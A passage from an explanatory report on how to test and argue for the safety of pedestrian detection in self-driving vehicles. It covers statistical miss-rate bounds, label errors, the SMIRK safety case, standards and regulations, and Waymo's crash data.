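Testing each release on new encounters solves the problem, but a company that updates its software every month would need 300 more wheelchair users every month. Alternatively, a separate team can reuse the same recordings if it keeps them secret and tells developers only whether the software passed. If the team allows at most ten attempts and stops at the first pass, it can divide the 5% error probability by ten. The test then needs about 530 encounters without a miss, instead of 300, to support a 1% miss rate. This correction no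 longer works once developers know which people the software missed.

### Errors in the answer key

Test labels contain mistakes too. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI and found at least 18% missing or inaccurate. Automated methods for finding such errors overlooked up to 66% of them.

Missing labels can make software look far better than it is, because people who are hard for annotators to see are often hard for software to detect. Suppose a test contains 10,000 people, but annotators overlook 100 of them. The software misses 50 of those 100 and one of the other 9,900. The measured miss rate is about 0.01%, but the true rate is 0.51%.

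Annotators can also label a mannequin or a poster as a person. If one label in 1,000 has this error, a set of 30,000 labels contains about 30 of them. Software that correctly ignores these objects appears to miss about 30 people, so it fails a test that permits no misses. Developers can correct this by checking every reported miss by eye, but they also have to search the images for unlabelled people, because checking the misses won't reveal anyone whom both the annotators and the software overlooked.

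A thorough search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had several annotators search each image and at least 11 people judge what each object was. Experts then checked samples of the old and new labels for visible objects of any class that the annotators had missed.

| Dataset | Visible objects missing from the original labels | Missing from the new labels |
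|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes, a set of street images | 11.1% | 3.8% |

KITTI's original figure is so high partly because it includes regions that the dataset deliberately left unlabelled. Many of the missing objects were also small. If we count only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, KITTI's missing labels come to 2.4% of the original number. That is still 240 times a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

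The ranking of detection programs stayed largely the same with the new labels, but their scores changed. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough to show which of two programs is better, but far too inaccurate to support a claim of a very low miss rate.

Errors in group labels matter most for small groups. If testers wrongly put ten people from clear daytime images into the BDD100K fog group, and the software detected them at its usual daytime rate, recall for the fog group would rise from 23% to about 36%. The same ten people would barely change recall for the clear daytime group.

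### Ways to get more evidence

Developers can find wheelchair users in fewer encounters by recording in places where wheelchair use is more common. Where 3% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, developers need about 10,000 pedestrian encounters to find 300 wheelchair users, compared with 300,000 in ordinary traffic. This approach assumes that wheelchair users in those places resemble those elsewhere in the service area. The selection must also be independent of the detector, which Hüger's risk-based selection was not.

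Staged tests avoid most label errors because testers know who is on the track, but repeated runs with the same people add little. With 20 wheelchair users, 50 runs each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs with the same person, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 39 independent runs. If none of them is a miss, they support a miss rate below about 7%. Testing 300 wheelchair users once each, again with no misses, would take fewer than a third as many runs and support a miss rate below about 1%. This bound still assumes that the participants, chairs and track conditions represent those on the street.

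Simulation produces large numbers of cases cheaply and labels every person correctly. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a simulated driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians, reports 173 misses in 61,845 cases within 50 metres, or 0.28%. But SMIRK uses only a few simulated characters, so these cases are far less varied than one would expect from their number.

The zero-miss bound also limits how well track tests can validate a simulation. Suppose a developer recreates 300 simulated encounters on a track, and the software never misses a real person after detecting the simulated one. Such misses could still occur in 1% of encounters, so millions of simulated successes would not by themselves show that the real miss rate is as low as 1 in 10,000.

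The remaining option is to use evidence from before the test, such as results from an earlier version of the system. Bayesian methods express this evidence as a prior and combine it with the new results. The prior affects the estimate most where test data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues replaced a pessimistic prior with an optimistic one, estimated recall in fog at dawn or dusk rose from 22% to 28%, while the clear daytime estimate barely changed.

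Salako and Muhammad use a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the earlier evidence can justify, and the method then makes the least favourable assumption about everything else. For a test without failures, their formula can be written for misses as

confidence = aG ÷ (aG + (1 − a)B),

where a is the assessor's confidence before the test that the software meets a stricter target. G is the chance of a clean test if the software only just meets that target, and B is the chance if it is just worse than the claimed miss rate.

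Suppose the claimed miss rate is 1 in 10,000 and the stricter target is 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the software meets the target, about 8,300 encounters without a miss are enough for 95% confidence in the claim. If the assessor is only 50% confident, the test needs about 33,000, slightly more than the 30,000 required without any prior evidence. The saving therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify the 90% confidence.

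In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, no amount of clean evidence after a single failure can restore 95% confidence. The prior evidence there leaves open the possibility that good software almost never makes one type of error, so a single error of that type strongly suggests that the software is bad. If the prior evidence rules out such low error rates, confidence can be restored, but this can take about a thousand times as many clean results as an analysis that ignores the type of error would require. The reliability targets are illustrative, but the examples show why a test record should state whether each failure was a miss or a ghost.

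Developers have the most prior evidence about standing adults, who appear in almost every recording. If they use that evidence to include fewer wheelchair users in a test, they are assuming that the software detects both groups about equally well, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

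## What a safety case can claim from the tests

If software detects all of 300 wheelchair users in a test, the result supports a claim that its miss rate is below about 1%. The safety case then has to connect that figure to a claim that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe on the streets where it will drive.

### From a test result to acceptable risk

The argument is easiest to build from the top down. Suppose a robotaxi company will tolerate at most one serious injury a year from missed pedestrians, and its fleet has to brake for a person a million times a year. At 40 km/h, a pedestrian has about a 33% risk of serious injury if the vehicle doesn't brake at all, on the American curve used earlier. The highest tolerable miss rate is therefore

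1 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.33) = about 3 in a million.

Showing this directly would take about a million encounters without a miss. A test with 300 encounters supports a limit more than 3,000 times as high, so the company needs other evidence, such as evidence that a second sensor rarely misses the same people as the first. The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues allows for this. It notes that redundancy elsewhere in the vehicle can reduce the requirement on the learned component, and that a supervising human can affect the requirement too.

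AMLAS doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. It suggests taking the limit from an existing system, a standard, or the views of experts and users. It also covers only the learned component. A careful argument about that component can therefore still rest on a vehicle-level limit that is far too lax.

With the requirement set, the argument runs back up from the tests to the vehicle. Each step can fail separately.

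| Step | What the company has to show | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Component requirement | The permitted miss rate follows from the tolerable harm | The company picked a rate its software already met |
| Test evidence | The software meets the limit on people it did not train on | Most of the misses fall on one small group |
| Operating setting | The streets resemble the test set | The service expands to a hospital district |
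| Link to harm | The vehicle responds in time to the people it detects | It detects a child but is driving too fast to stop |
| Remaining doubts | The company knows what it has not tested and has a plan for it | Nobody has tested a person lying on the road |

### SMIRK as a worked example

Few safety cases can be inspected in this much detail. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the 2022 Swedish safety case for a simulated driver-assistance system, is an early exception. It follows all six stages of AMLAS, and its developers published the software, data and test records.

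SMIRK's operating limits are narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The developers did not design SMIRK to detect people sitting or lying on the road.

"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe", a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, identifies two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking when nothing is there. It rates a missed pedestrian as more severe but also highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. A robotaxi company can't reuse that reasoning because its vehicle has no driver. It would need a stricter limit on misses for the same software.

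When SMIRK's radar reports an object that the car would reach within four seconds, the software checks the camera image for a pedestrian. It must miss pedestrians within 50 metres in no more than 7% of images. It must also detect upright people whatever their pose, size or appearance. The requirements on size and appearance came from a formal review, in which engineers from the partner organisations looked for gaps in the draft.

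The data contain eight simulated characters, each in 616 scenes. The developers used three characters to build the software and two for their own tests. Engineers from a separate company then ran the final test on three new characters: a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker. Testing on new characters was a sound choice, but the test used one of each type, so its 208,884 images show only three people.

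SMIRK also uses a second network to filter out false detections. It compares each detection with the training data and rejects any that look too unfamiliar. The table shows the final results with and without the filter.

| Measure | Limit | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
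| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK meets its limit on false detections only with the filter, which increases misses within 50 metres by a factor of about 18. It also has two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which is within the 3% limit used in the results but above the 1% limit in the written requirement.

The paper concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements. It treats children as the most difficult group and shows that the software misses the boy in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres. But its results by group suggest that the software does worse on the construction worker, the only man in the final test. The filter raises misses in the male slice from 54 to 2,600, and all the added misses are within 50 metres, where each character appears in roughly 29,000 images. The software therefore misses the construction worker in about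 9% of those images, above the 7% limit.

This estimate assumes that the three characters appear equally often at close range, which they should, since they act out the same scenes. The filter was meant to reject cones and cubes, but it also rejected the construction worker, probably because it had not been trained on work clothes. Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK is designed to keep rejecting it, so such misses would tend to come in long runs. The car did stop for the construction worker in all four simulated drives that included him, which is reassuring, but four drives are far too few to show that it would do so reliably.

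The whole-car tests also show that detecting a pedestrian doesn't always prevent a collision. The developers ran 25 drives with a pedestrian on a collision course, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of settings so that every pair of settings for two different parameters appeared in at least one drive. SMIRK detected the pedestrian in the first possible image every time, yet the car hit the pedestrian twice. In one drive, the car was travelling at 58 km/h when a woman 20 metres away ran towards it, and it hit her at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact.

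### What simulation stops SMIRK from claiming

SMIRK's data had to include every type of pedestrian in its operating setting. The developers took the list of types from the simulator's catalogue of characters, so the data were complete only with respect to the people the simulator could draw. The road workers and children in the catalogue were all male, and the eight characters included no wheelchair users. The safety case therefore provides no evidence of how well SMIRK would detect the people on a real country road.

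The simulated surroundings were also too simple to test properly for false detections. Apart from moving clouds, the background hardly changed, and the only objects that could fool the software were basic shapes such as cones and pyramids. SMIRK never braked for one of these shapes in 13 drives, but that is little evidence of how it would respond to signposts, animals or shadows.

The radar results have a similar weakness. Every pedestrian, including the boy, had the same radar signature, although a real child reflects less than an adult. The camera software starts checking only after the radar reports an object, so a late radar detection would delay every later step. According to the paper, more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The paper also cites earlier work in which two simulators produced considerably different results for very similar scenes.

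SMIRK's developers say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Their safety case is useful mainly because it shows how to write one and because outsiders can recalculate its results, as with the construction worker.

Companies with driverless vehicles have since described their own safety cases. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published an outline of its argument in 2021, and Waymo published an account of its approach in 2023. In a June 2026 post on its safety data, Waymo (2026) says its software goes through a formal safety review before deployment and points to a paper with the acceptance criteria. These documents are closer to real operation than SMIRK, but Aurora's outline and Waymo's 2023 account don't include miss rates for children or wheelchair users that an outsider could check.

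### Rewriting "detects pedestrians reliably"

Nobody can test the claim that a vehicle "detects pedestrians reliably", because it doesn't specify which pedestrians it covers or how often the vehicle may miss one.

*Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article by the German research institute Fraunhofer, suggests narrowing such claims. Its example covers people who are 50 to 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden. These limits make the claim testable, but they leave out people in serious danger. Someone lying on the road may be only 30 centimetres high. A person within 3 metres could be right in front of the bumper, and a child coming out from between parked vans is more than half hidden at first.

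The table rewrites the claim for an invented robotaxi service. Each row adds to the one above it.

| What the company adds | Wording |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The vehicle detects pedestrians reliably. |
| Population | It detects adults on foot, children at least 1 metre tall and people in manual wheelchairs |
| Distance | who are within 30 metres and in or beside its path, |
| Conditions | in dry weather, by day or under street lighting, at up to 40 km/h, |
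| Scoring rule | early enough to stop before reaching them, |
| Miss-rate bound | in at least 99% of encounters with each group, at 95% confidence. |
| Exclusions | The claim does not cover people lying on the road, people more than half hidden, people in reflective clothing at night, or users of powered wheelchairs. |

Naming the groups prevents the company from using results for standing adults as evidence about wheelchair users. The claim also needs to state speed and detection distance together, because stopping distance increases with speed. From 40 km/h, the vehicle needs 14.4 metres to stop on the braking figures used earlier, so detection at 30 metres leaves about 1.4 seconds before it must brake. At 70 km/h it would need about 37 metres, so detection at 30 metres would be too late for it to stop in time.

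The scoring rule matters just as much. SMIRK counts a miss only if the software draws no box, and counts a badly placed box as a false detection. The rewritten claim instead depends on whether the vehicle could still stop, so a detection that comes too late counts as a miss.

The 99% comes from 300 independent encounters with each group and no misses. For the fleet that brakes for people a million times a year, it leaves room for up to 10,000 misses, compared with a tolerable number of about three, a gap that the original wording hid. The true number of misses may be far lower, but these tests can't show that.

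### What to do about each exclusion

Writing down an exclusion doesn't protect the people it leaves out. The company can collect data on them, restrict where or when the vehicle operates, add a safeguard, or accept the remaining risk and justify it. The table shows how these options apply to the exclusions in the rewritten claim, and to rain and snow, which are left out because the claim covers only dry weather.

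| Excluded case | Collect data | Restrict operation | Add a safeguard | Accept and justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person lying on the road | Stage dummies in several positions | Impractical, because people can fall anywhere | Brake for any solid object, and stay put after a collision | Hard to defend, because the likely harm is grave |
| Person more than half hidden | Stage people coming out from behind vehicles | Avoid school streets at busy times | Slow down beside parked vehicles | Possible only if the company states the speed at which it could still hit someone |
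| Reflective clothing at night | Run track tests with several outfits and levels of lighting | Avoid known roadworks after dark | Check that lidar detects the same people | Hard to defend after the failures of driver-assistance cars |
| Powered wheelchair | Recruit people who use different models | Impractical on public streets | Give way to unidentified moving objects | Hard to defend, because these users are on the streets every day |
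| Rain or snow | Record through a winter | Suspend the service | Slow down when the sensors' range falls | Reasonable where it almost never snows, if the service stops when it does |

Restricting operation works only when the company can recognise the excluded case in advance. It can check the weather forecast, but it can't know whether a wheelchair user will be around the next corner, so it needs data or a safeguard for people who may appear on any street.

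A safeguard also needs its own evidence. If the company relies on lidar to detect road workers the camera software misses, it has to test the lidar on the people the camera missed and count the unnecessary braking the lidar causes. SMIRK's filter was meant to prevent false detections, but it caused most of the misses at close range.

The right response for driver assistance may also be wrong for a self-driving vehicle. When SMIRK rejects a detection as unreliable, it leaves the braking to the driver. A robotaxi has to respond itself, for example by slowing down until it can identify what is ahead.

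### What the standards ask about data and people

When SMIRK's developers applied AMLAS, which dates from 2021, they required their image data to be relevant (matching the vehicle's camera and roads), complete (covering the full range of people and distances), balanced (representing each group adequately) and accurate (correctly labelled). These criteria are sensible, but the developer decides what satisfies them.

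Developers have considerable freedom in deciding what counts as balanced data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* compares its data with Swedish figures for people aged 19 and under, who made up 23% of the population, 27% of pedestrians in accidents and 12% of those in deadly accidents. A boy accounts for 12.5% of the pedestrians in SMIRK's data. That looks balanced against the figure for deadly accidents, but it is about half the age group's share of the population and of pedestrians in all accidents. The developers used deadly accidents as their main guide, then raised the share of women for fairness.

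The third edition of UL 4600, a voluntary standard, came out in March 2023. It sets out the claims a safety case should contain and calls for evidence to support them. Hoss and colleagues found that the early draft covers sensing, perception and machine learning in detail but doesn't prescribe particular tests. A company has to report its rate of missed objects, but it decides which groups of people to report separately and what rate is acceptable.

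The 2019 version of ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a system fault, covered driver assistance. According to Hoss and colleagues, it stated that it was probably not sufficient for higher levels of automation. The full standard, which replaced it in June 2022, also covers self-driving vehicles. It calls for developers to identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a low sun or an unusual posture, test the ones they know about and search for others. This helps developers find gaps in a test set, but the standard doesn't specify how many wheelchair users the set should include.

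ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full standard. It treats a dataset as a safety-related product with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. A developer therefore has to explain which people the dataset should contain and keep the dataset up to date, for instance when new kinds of scooter appear.

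None of the four documents sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians or a minimum number of people to include from any group. This flexibility is reasonable, because a campus shuttle and a motorway truck need different evidence. But a company can follow all four and still test its system on very few wheelchair users, so an assessor has to read the numbers behind a claim of compliance.

### What the law requires

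The older UN rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, took effect in 2021 and applies to motorway systems with a driver ready to take over. Its perception requirements are unusually specific. According to Hoss and colleagues, it sets a minimum field of view and requires tests with small targets, such as pedestrians and powered two-wheelers, near the edges of that view. An independent technical service chooses the test details, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one fixed test.

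The UN's broader 2026 rules rely more on the maker's safety case, safety management and monitoring after launch. Their benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. This approach suits vehicles that operate in very different settings, but it leaves the choice of test population largely to the maker and the authority that assesses the case.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires them to detect and respond to other road users, including vulnerable ones. It also mentions an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A company would need about 30 million hours without a death to support that target with 95% confidence, and it can't accumulate that many in road tests before launch. The target combines deaths across all groups, so a vehicle could meet it while being unusually dangerous to one small group.

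In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The principles, and how the authorities apply them, determine how much evidence a company must provide about children or disabled people.

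The United States has no federal process for approving self-driving vehicles before they go on the road. Makers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which don't include a test of self-driving perception. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes. States such as California also require their own permits. A 2024 NHTSA rule on driver assistance will require new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians in daylight and darkness by September 2029.

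None of these rules sets a separate miss rate for children, wheelchair users or cyclists. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what companies choose to measure before launch, and on crash data afterwards.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most crash data of any company with driverless cars in the United States. Its September 2026 update covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Its vehicles had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists than human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Counting all injury crashes, Waymo had 0.67 per million miles and human drivers had 3.77.

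The previous edition of the data, which covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, gives the crash counts used to calculate such percentages. Waymo counts every crash in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. The ranges in the last column are calculated from these counts, assuming the human figures are exact.

| Injury crashes with | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
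|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 81 | 6 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclists | 56 | 9 | 84% | 69% to 93% |
| Motorcyclists | 38 | 6 | 84% | 66% to 94% |

Even the lower ends of these ranges are large reductions, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The expected figures are the greater source of uncertainty. Waymo calculates them from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its vehicles drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night.

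Waymo also raises the crash figures for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That estimate is a national average that covers all injury crashes, and drivers may be more likely to report a crash with a pedestrian. Without the correction, Waymo would still have an advantage, but a smaller one. The expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 81 to about 55, and the reduction from 93% to 89%. For cyclists, the reduction would fall from 84% to about 76%.

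Waymo's own researchers produced these comparisons, but they have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and release the list of crashes so that others can check their work. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said in Waymo's June post that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions.

A separate IIHS study, published in July 2026, covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. For crashes of all kinds, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.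 The study supports Waymo's overall result, but neither article gives separate figures for pedestrians or cyclists.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that IIHS president David Harkey also warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The article cites some critics who say that comparing new vehicles full of sensors with an average fleet of older cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic braking. It also cites Koopman, who says that summary dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases.

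The complaint about older cars matters if the question is whether Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. It matters less for a pedestrian, who faces the drivers and cars already on the road. Waymo similarly says that its comparison measures the effect on current road safety. Koopman's criticism is harder to answer by driving more miles, because an average can improve while a rare failure remains.

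The record also applies only to the places and roads it covers. Analysts are concerned that the vehicles drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic.

### Why crash rates and recall can't replace each other

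Waymo's record is strong evidence that its vehicles injure fewer pedestrians overall, but it provides almost no evidence about how often they fail to detect wheelchair users. Suppose one pedestrian crash in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user. Human drivers would then be expected to have about 0.08 such crashes over the 220.6 million miles. Even if Waymo's vehicles were ten times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers, they would be expected to have only 0.8 such crashes, with a 44% chance of having none.

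Most misses also don't appear in crash data, because no crash follows. The vehicle may fail to detect a wheelchair user who stays on the pavement, or one who notices the vehicle and waits. A driver in another lane may stop first. The same miss could cause a serious injury on another day.

High recall doesn't guarantee a low crash rate either. Suppose a vehicle has 10,000 encounters in which it must brake for someone. It fails to detect the person in 0.1% of them, or 10 encounters. In 1% of the rest, or about 100, it detects the person but predicts their path wrongly, drives too fast or brakes too late. Halving the miss rate would prevent only five of the 110 failures. In SMIRK's two collisions and the Tempe crash, the system also detected the person but failed at a later step.

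A company with a large fleet can use its ordinary driving to measure recall for rare groups. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, as assumed earlier, a fleet that passes 10 million pedestrians passes about 10,000 wheelchair users, nearly all without a crash. People can search a random sample of the recordings for wheelchair users, without relying on the vehicle's own detections. For each one they find, the company can check whether the software detected that person in time to stop, even if the vehicle didn't need to.
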